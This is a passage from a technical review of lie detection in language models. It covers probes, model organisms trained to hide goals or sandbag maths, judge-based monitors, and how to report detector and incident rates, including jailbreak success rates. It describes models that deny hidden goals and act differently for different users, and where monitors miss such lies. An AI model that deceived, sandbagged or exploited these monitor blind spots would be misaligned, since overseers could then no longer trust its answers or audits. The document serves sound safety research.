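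Unreliable labels were a serious problem. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about how the researchers had produced them. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently if it believes it wrote the message, 46% were unstable. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples but only six of ten examples from games. The 0.95 on familiar lies therefore measures how well a detector predicts the labels, and part of that score may come from learning the labeller's habits.

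### Lies that come from training

In all of these tests, researchers got models to lie by instructing or pressuring them. A model that had picked up a hidden goal in training might lie without any such prompt. Cooney and colleagues compared the two situations using model organisms, which researchers train to misbehave in order to study that behavior.

They trained 13 of these from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind treats the user as female. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English. In every case, the model reasons openly about its secret in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer.

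The prompted lies came from trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers used 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They tested two kinds of probe and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each reply. The "Did you lie?" probe uses the model's activations while the model answers that question. The table gives medians for the two base models and the organisms made from them.

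| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's method has an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranks many of the lies above honest replies. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.52, close to chance, because it misses almost all of the lies at the strict threshold, which allows a false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores for lies and honest replies followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.54 at that threshold.

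Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt, to test whether the fine-tuning or the type of lie had caused the poor results. Apollo's method and the unrelated questions again had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50. Their AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.70, above chance but far below their scores on the trivia lies, so they detect this sort of lie poorly even when it comes from a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning the model had weakened the probe.

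The researchers' prompted judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it could read their reasoning, and the researchers had discarded replies whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief, which left the lies this judge was best placed to catch. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, the judge scored only 0.53, while Apollo's method scored 0.84. The judge probably did badly there because Llama writes no separate reasoning before it answers.

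Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Newer models are more likely to write out their reasoning, which could account for some of the judge's improvement. The comparison covers only prompted lies, so it doesn't show whether lies that models were trained to tell also get easier to detect.

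### Much more training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues got far better results on seven of the same types of organism. Their training set was much larger, and a reader can identify most of the lies in it from the text, for example because a statement contradicts an earlier tool result. They tested whether probes trained on these lies would also recognise a false denial of a hidden goal, which a reader can't identify from the text alone.

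The researchers' largest probe is a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens together. After the model's denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They tested the probe on eight model organisms, seven existing and one new. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that fails at maths.

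These results are strong evidence that the earlier probes were too limited. But the researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't, which removed many ambiguous cases. The probe also wasn't clearly better than simply comparing the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No", which gave a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe.

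In one test, two model organisms denied having the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Differences between the two models could have contributed to this result. Comparing true and false denials from a single organism avoids that problem, but the denials then answer different questions.

The new model organism shows a limit on using probes to audit a model before release. The researchers trained it to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to behave normally for free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who happened to ask as a free user would learn almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal when serving free users.

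### What it would take to trust a silent detector

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds some useful evidence to an audit, even if it responds more to misbehaviour in general than to lies. The strong hope is that a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model has no hidden goal.

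The strong hope depends on what we can infer when the detector doesn't fire. If π is the probability of a hidden goal before the test, then after a denial that the detector does not flag,

odds of a hidden goal = π / (1 − π) × (1 − R) / (1 − F)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. For a negative result to lower that chance below 5%, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate needs a recall of about 79%. If the "Did you lie?" probe had a 1% false-positive rate on the organisms, its balanced accuracy of 0.65 would imply a recall of 31%, and a negative result would lower the chance only to about 15%.

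A recall of 94%, which the probe achieved on lies to business customers, would bring the probability below 2%. But R has to be the recall on lies told by the model being examined, and nobody knows that number. Asking the model many similar questions doesn't help much if the probe misses the lies in all of them for the same reason.

Testing the strong hope is also circular. To use an organism as a test, researchers must first show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that some method can detect in at least some setting. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach for now and that the weak hope remains plausible. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results strengthen the case for the weak hope but don't solve the circularity.

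### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition in July 2026, tested many methods on the same data. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from three families, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. One leaderboard allowed only methods that use text and questions put to the model, and the other also allowed access to the model's internals. EleutherAI, an open research group that led for most of the month, published its mean AUROC over the three families for the two validation sets.

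| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' prompted judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' probe on the mean activation | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' probe on a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The simple judge had almost solved Iris before the competition began, so good scores there mean little. Every baseline in the table was close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI had a small judge model answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then list the claims in the reply and check them against its own knowledge. This is more fact-checking than lie detection, and it works when a lie is a false claim about the world and the judge has the knowledge to check it.

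A judge model can detect lies even when the reply contains no claim to check. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and followed each with an identical denial of knowing the answer. Three judges from different model families separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Predicting from whether a judge could answer the question itself gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to answer the same questions correctly. The knowledge direction of Al Zami and colleagues scored about as well on identical denials, but it too could be responding to how well known an answer is rather than to whether this particular model is lying.

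EleutherAI later ran five of its linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets, but on at least one it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. EleutherAI's final entry used only one probe, and only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no checkable claims.

The team had also chosen its methods by repeatedly submitting to these validation sets, so its scores there are probably optimistic. The organisers ranked the final entries on ten hidden datasets. Al Zami and colleagues, who could read eight of them, found that an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth of 30. Their own detector, which combined the knowledge direction with one based on deceptive roles, averaged 0.657 and scored 0.189 on one dataset. The winning method with access to internals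 prompted the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

### Ways to make probes transfer better

Some failures seem easy to fix. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding examples in varied styles to the training data brought the average back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen. This fixes transfer between writing styles, which is an easier problem than transfer between kinds of lie. Kumar also found that a probe using a single direction had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one using five or more directions could recover the signal.

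Natarajan and colleagues matched the probe to the type of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts that followed the prompts explained only 2.5%. They then wrote prompts for particular types of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

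| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original prompts | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for its average performance | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The best single probe gained 0.032 and the matched probes gained 0.108. But the researchers picked each matched probe after seeing its score on the test data, so some of that gain is luck and 0.108 is an upper limit. On synthetic data, probes matched in advance often beat the original prompts, which suggests at least part of the gain is real.

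The gains from matching varied widely. On one set of ordinary lies, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.984, and matching added 0.001. On lies about known facts under pressure, matching raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. A company following this advice would need to know which lies to expect. Even the mean AUROC of 0.797 is low for a monitor. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC would catch roughly 13% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%.

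A third approach restricts which parts of the activations a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* first finds the main directions along which activations vary. A language model then reads the examples at the extremes of each direction and picks the directions that seem to concern deception in general. Training the probe on only these directions closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

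Al Zami and colleagues avoided training on lies. They had a model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. On Llama, the resulting direction averaged 0.916 in their transfer test, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. It also did better on Mistral and Gemma but worse on Qwen, at 0.453 against 0.559. However, it may not be detecting deception, because a direction made from flattering and blunt characters, none of them deceptive, did slightly better on Llama when the dataset of knowledge denials was left out.

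### Whether the model was lying at all

Most of these studies call a statement a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they take the model's belief to be whatever it says when nobody is pressuring it. EleutherAI points out that this definition doesn't require any intention to mislead. It therefore counts one example from Liars' Bench as a lie even though no reader would be fooled. In that example, a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

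A model can also say something false without believing the opposite, in which case a probe that finds no lie might be right. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this or just learn to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. An earlier model organism, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user in 23% of the tests where gender mattered.

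The researchers checked whether the hidden belief affected how their own model organisms handled new tasks. The gender organisms made the expected assumption in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, although training had also shaped the written reasoning that the researchers relied on.

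Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in many of these experiments, is particularly unreliable when asked about itself. When asked 22 questions about hidden goals and training, the ordinary version falsely confessed to four things, including having a hidden objective. On questions about four other hidden behaviours, it made false confessions 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. These errors affect any method that asks Llama whether it lied.

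Wrong answer keys add more noise. Liars' Bench takes its hazardous questions from a published test, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of that test's questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer. Their automated check disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels in one Liars' Bench dataset. If every disagreement were a labelling error, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 on that dataset.

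Doubts about what a model believes can also be used to excuse a detector that fails. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe scored 0.63 on the maths organism because the model lacked belief in its hidden goal. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose. But a denial then contradicts earlier text, which is the kind of lie the probe learned from, so the improvement doesn't show what the model believed before it saw the example.

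### Deceiving with true statements

A detector of false statements will miss deception that uses only true ones. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a witness in an American court case who was asked whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

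Berger first tested whether three small models could deceive without lying. Each model answered 97 questions by choosing among an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. When told to deceive without lying and shown two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it 22 times, which is no better than chance.

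He then trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. He trained one version on isolated statements and the other on statements presented as replies to questions, and ran both on all three kinds of answer.

| Model and training text | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isolated statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, replies | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
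| Gemma, isolated statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, replies | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, isolated statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, replies | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

The probes trained on isolated statements caught far fewer misleading answers than lies. Putting the statements in a dialogue narrowed the gap and reduced false positives, but even the lowest false-positive rate, 5.2%, is too high for monitoring ordinary traffic.

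The dialogue probes may be detecting irrelevance rather than deception. In one example, the question is what a hippopotamus eats, and the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. This doesn't answer the question, so a probe that flags irrelevant replies would catch it too. Adding honest but irrelevant answers to the test would show whether the probes flag those as well.

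## How to report a detector, or an incident rate, when the event is rare

Readers need enough numbers to work out how a detector would perform on their own traffic. Those numbers come from bad cases sorted by type, ordinary traffic, and a dataset that someone else built.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has a harm classifier that flags conversations in which its chatbot helps someone write scam messages. Before testing it, the company decides to count whole conversations rather than messages, and to call a conversation harmful only if the chatbot supplied usable text. It uses 10,000 harmless conversations from March to set two thresholds, one with a false-positive rate of at most 1% and one with a rate of at most 0.1%, and doesn't change them afterwards.

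The test set has 500 harmful conversations, 125 of each of four types, and 500 hard negatives, such as a conversation in which a bank employee drafts fraud-awareness training, so 50% of the test set is harmful. The new dataset comes from another team and has 200 conversations of each class. Accuracy is measured at each detector's best threshold.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC on the new dataset |
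|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text length | 54% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Word counts | 68% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Harm classifier | 80% | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The classifier beats word counts by 0.14 on its own test set and by 0.22 on the new one, so it has learned more than the vocabulary of the test set.

To find the realized false-positive rate, the team runs the classifier on 20,000 conversations from April. The team reads only the flagged conversations, counts the harmless ones, and divides that count by 20,000. Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so including harmful conversations in the 20,000 hardly changes the rate. Brackets in the next table give 95% intervals.

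| Measure | 1% budget | 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all 500 harmful conversations | 70% (66–74%) | 42% (38–46%) |
| Recall, direct requests | 97% | 78% |
| Recall, requests framed as fiction | 88% | 56% |
| Recall, requests in translation | 70% | 30% |
| Recall, requests spread over many messages | 25% (18–33%) | 3% (1–8%) |
| Recall, new dataset | 48% (41–55%) | 18% (13–24%) |
| False-positive rate, hard negatives | 12% | 3% |
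| Realized false-positive rate, April traffic | 1.4% (1.2–1.6%) | 0.18% (0.13–0.25%) |
| Precision at a base rate of 1% | 34% | 70% |
| Precision at 0.1% | 4.8% | 19% |
| Precision at 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Alerts per 1,000 conversations, base rate 0.1% | 14.7 | 2.2 |

Both thresholds exceeded their budgets in April. The classifier misses most requests that build up over many messages, and a scammer who notices this can build up every request that way. The precision figures assume the recall measured on the team's own test set. With the new dataset's recall of 18%, precision at the stricter threshold would be 9% instead of 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

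### Two published checklists

Abbasi and colleagues end their study of hijacked-agent detectors with seven recommendations:

1. Report AUROC, calibrated average precision, and precision at a fixed threshold, all with intervals and at stated attack rates.
2. Describe the mix of harmless cases, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and recall for each attack pattern.
3. Report tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test whose tool also appeared in training.
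4. Fix thresholds without using test data.
5. Include a baseline that uses only surface content, and alter any cue that an attacker controls.
6. Compare each transfer test with a detector trained on the target benchmark, and explain how failed attacks are labelled.
7. Test released monitors in the same way, with their own decision rules.

Tool coverage is the least familiar item. When the researchers hid tool names at test time, the AUROC of the detector that uses the order of tool calls fell from 0.936 with every tool known to 0.674 with none, and its false-positive rate at the fixed threshold rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept that rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. A simpler detector that ignores tool names stayed at an AUROC of 0.830. For a chat classifier, a comparable figure might be the share of test conversations in languages that appeared in training.

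Tehabsim and colleagues have a shorter list for jailbreak detectors. They recommend that researchers describe the calibration data, report the realized false-positive rate on traffic like that seen in deployment, and give recall for each attack family at a stated false-positive budget, preferably 1%. They treat AUROC as secondary. For detectors that compare prompts with stored examples, they also recommend testing several sets of examples and auditing their contents. When they audited the malicious examples MTK used with Llama-2, they found three badly formatted prompts. Over 50 draws of the examples, MTK's AUROC for the SAA attack rose with the number of badly formatted prompts in the set, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

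The two teams differ most in how they set a threshold. Abbasi and colleagues choose one that gives a fixed recall on the training data, while Tehabsim and colleagues choose one that gives a fixed false-positive rate. Fixing the false-positive rate suits a monitor better, because a company usually knows how many false alarms it can handle.

Tehabsim and colleagues never give a base rate, so readers have to assume one to calculate precision from their figures. Abbasi and colleagues give a range of 1% to 10%, which is too high for most chatbot harms. They also recommend surface baselines and transfer tests, which Tehabsim and colleagues' list leaves out. Neither list includes an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

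### Which number to put first

The best headline number depends on what the detector is for.

If people review the flagged cases, the useful number is how many bad cases they will find among those they have time to read. Suppose the invented company has 100,000 conversations a day, 0.1% of them harmful. With the stricter threshold, reviewers would read 222 conversations and find 42 harmful ones. With the looser threshold, they would find 70 but would have to read 1,469.

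A report on a detector that blocks automatically should give the realized false-positive rate first, with a separate figure for hard negatives, because the users most likely to be blocked by mistake are those with legitimate reasons to discuss the subject. At the same base rate, the stricter threshold blocks about four harmless conversations for each harmful one it stops, and the looser one blocks 20. The report should also give the lowest recall on any attack type next to the false-positive rate.

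An audit before release is partly a search for failures nobody has seen yet. Recall matters most in this search, because a false alarm only takes some of an auditor's time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same argument for scanners that check tests of AI agents for faults. If the auditors also want to report how often a failure happens, they need to correct the flag rate for the scanner's errors.

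A claim that a model is honest relies on the detector not firing. The relevant metric is therefore the detector's recall on the kind of lie the claim rules out, told by the same model, as the earlier calculation for hidden goals showed.

### Estimating how often something happens

Developers increasingly publish rates of deception or harm that come from an automated judge. The judge's flag rate includes false alarms and leaves out misses. By the relation used earlier to compare judges, a true rate of π gives

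flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F = F + π(R − F)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form for AI failure rates and notes that it assumes R is greater than F.

Suppose a judge with 80% recall flags 2.0% of replies.

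| False-positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.2 / 78.2 = 0.26% |
| 1.9% | 0.1 / 78.1 = 0.13% |
| 2.0% | 0 |

A 0.2 percentage point increase in F lowers the estimate from about one reply in 400 to zero. Recall matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the first estimate would rise only to 0.34%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations, where false positives cause most of the error when a condition is rare and misses cause most of it when the condition is common.

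Measuring F this precisely takes a lot of labels. If the judge wrongly flagged 90 of 5,000 harmless replies, F, its false-positive rate, would be 1.8%, with an interval of about 1.5% to 2.2%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%. Narrowing the interval on F to 0.1 percentage points either way would take nearly 70,000 harmless replies.

Reading a random sample of the flagged replies is much cheaper. This gives the precision, and

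π = flag rate × precision / R

In the first row of the table, about 10% of flags would be correct. If reviewers read 300 flags and found 31 correct, the estimated rate would be 0.26%, with an interval of about 0.18% to 0.36% if recall is 80%. This interval is narrower than the range from labelling 5,000 harmless replies, because reviewers label only flagged replies, any of which could be a false alarm.

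When the event is common, the corrected rate is far less sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of skills, with a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, and correcting for these error rates gave an estimate of 26.5%. If the false-positive rate had been two percentage points higher, the estimate would still have been 24.5%.

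When the flag rate is below F, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and set the estimate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. That cutoff is the model's false-positive rate on 94 dissimilar pairs, of which it misjudged three, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. When the estimate is zero, false alarms alone could explain the flags, but the event may still happen.

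Misses can also make a reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents that handle transactions. If a judge like that reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share could be between 29% and 56%. This range is only illustrative, because the recall and the flag rate are calculated over different units. On one system the judge flagged nothing, and correcting for misses cannot recover a defect rate from zero flags.

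One way around the problem is to measure the event within a subset where it is more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy, which appear in about one in a thousand reports. The researchers corrected the count only within reports selected by an initial filter, where the rate was about a thousand times higher. A company could do the same with a keyword screen, but it would have to estimate separately how many cases the screen misses.

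### Judges that are language models

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the flag rate, recall (R) and false-positive rate (F). In simulations of a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the new interval contained it about 95% of the time.

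They also derive how to divide a limited number of human labels:

harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1 / flag rate − 1) × √[F / (1 − R)]

For a flag rate of 2.0%, a false positive rate of 1.8% and recall of 80%, this gives about 15 harmless cases for each harmful one. A balanced set would use too many labels to measure recall, which has little effect on the estimate.

The correction uses only R and F, so the labelled set can contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic does. But R and F have to be the same in the labelled set as in real traffic, and F often differs because it depends on which harmless cases the set contains.

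Lee and colleagues also compared a corrected judge with using only human labels on a random sample. Their result implies that if a judge makes both kinds of error equally often and the true rate is 1%, it must be slightly more than 99% accurate to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, given the same number of randomly chosen labels. At a true rate of 0.1%, it must be about 99.9% accurate. A mediocre judge is therefore more useful for finding rare cases to read than for estimating how often they occur.

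Comparing two models is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators correct one model's results with a judge's error rates measured on another. The correction formula divides by R − F, so any mismatch in the error rates has a large effect when that difference is small. On a set of biology questions, one judge's R − F was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison on these questions, using shared error rates led to the confident conclusion that the more accurate model was worse.

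Fiedler recommends checking R − F for each model before trusting a correction. He got more stable comparisons from a refined form of prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's raw rate by the average gap between human and judge labels on a sample of each model's answers. Lee and colleagues reject the basic form of that method because it becomes biased when the labelled sample has a different base rate from the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore suits an enriched labelled set, while prediction-powered inference suits a random sample of each model's own output.

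Some researchers report both the raw and the corrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. A program first counts the violations it can verify, and then a judge that flags too many cases examines the rest. The main result uses the judge's raw flags, and the corrected rate appears beside it as a sensitivity check.

### What this means for published rates

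OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's replies as deceptive. If its test-set precision of 81% and recall of 84% held on real traffic, the true rate would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or 2.0%. If only half the flags were correct and recall stayed at 84%, the true rate would be 1.25%.

The comparison with o3, for which the monitor flagged 4.8% of replies, is even less certain. If the monitor had 84% recall and wrongly flagged 1.5% of honest replies from both models, the true rates would be 4.0% for o3 and 0.7% for GPT-5, a much larger improvement than the one in the flag rates. But if it wrongly flagged 4.2% of o3's honest replies and 1.5% of GPT-5's, the two models would be about equally deceptive.

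False positives can distort measured rates more when a category is rarer. Williams and colleagues counted 63 replies with disallowed harassment per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, and a false-positive rate of 0.063% would account for all of them. They acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect. Over several releases, their forecasts correlated closely with the rates they later measured (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but the same graders produced both numbers, so consistent false positives would appear in both and leave the correlation high. At 63 per 100,000, their sample of about 700,000 conversations would contain roughly 440 harassment flags, few enough for people to check if privacy rules allow it.

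False alarms can also cluster in one kind of request. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one evaluation score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policies permit such translations.

### Attack success rates

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. An automated evaluator normally decides which attempts succeeded, so its false positives make attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are.

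*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels. In one of its two datasets, people judged 73 of the 330 replies that were not refusals to be successful jailbreaks, so always answering "failed" would be 77.9% accurate. The prompted judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, making 34% fewer errors than the constant answer. The best evaluator, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It was 95.2% accurate, making 78% fewer errors than the constant answer.

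The reported percentages imply that JailbreakBench's judge has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 12%, and that JADES has a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The next table applies these rates to attacks of different strengths.

| True success rate | Measured by JailbreakBench's judge | Measured by JADES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 48% |
| 10% | 18% | 13% |
| 1% | 12% | 4.8% |
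| 0% | 12% | 3.9% |

With JailbreakBench's judge, a defence that cut successful attacks from 10% to 1% would appear to cut them only from 18% to 12%. The error rates will differ on other data. On Mu's second dataset, which includes refusals, JADES had a higher false-positive rate, 5.8%.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from this error, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply. With a false-positive rate of 3.9% and independent errors, 25 failed attempts would produce at least one flag 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that tries many versions of a prompt, had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterward. This adjustment removes false successes but doesn't restore missed ones, so the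 new ranking could also be wrong if the judge misses more successes for some attacks than for others.

Evaluators' labels also differ from human judgments of what counts as success. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that HarmBench's classifier had marked as harmful, and only three contained actionable harm. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 3% to 20%. If that range applied to an attack with a reported success rate of 40%, between 1% and 8% of attempts would have produced something a person could act on.

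Yet HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human labels in 88.3% of cases on Mu's second dataset. Those human labels count partial success as success, while Tehabsim and colleagues applied a stricter test, so many of the 37 replies they rejected may have been flagged correctly under a looser definition. Because of the audit, Tehabsim and colleagues left estimates of harm out of their main results.

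### What to report when time is short

Collecting enough labelled positives to measure recall is laborious when the events are rare, as *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* notes. The paper calculates that 100 are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. Developers can write or provoke harmful cases instead, but this risks introducing artifacts.

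Most of the other figures take little work to produce. The constant baseline needs only arithmetic, a word-count classifier trains in minutes, and the formula gives precision and alert counts. To measure the invented classifier's realized false-positive rate, reviewers would read about 294 flagged conversations, which would take about 15 hours at three minutes each. Labelling all 20,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours.

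A team that can report only a few figures for a detector should give its realized false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment, its recall at the same threshold for each type of bad case, and its recall on a dataset from a different source, along with the number of cases behind each figure. Readers can then calculate precision and the number of alerts for whatever base rate they expect. For an incident rate, the essential figures are the flag rate, the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, and the judge's recall.
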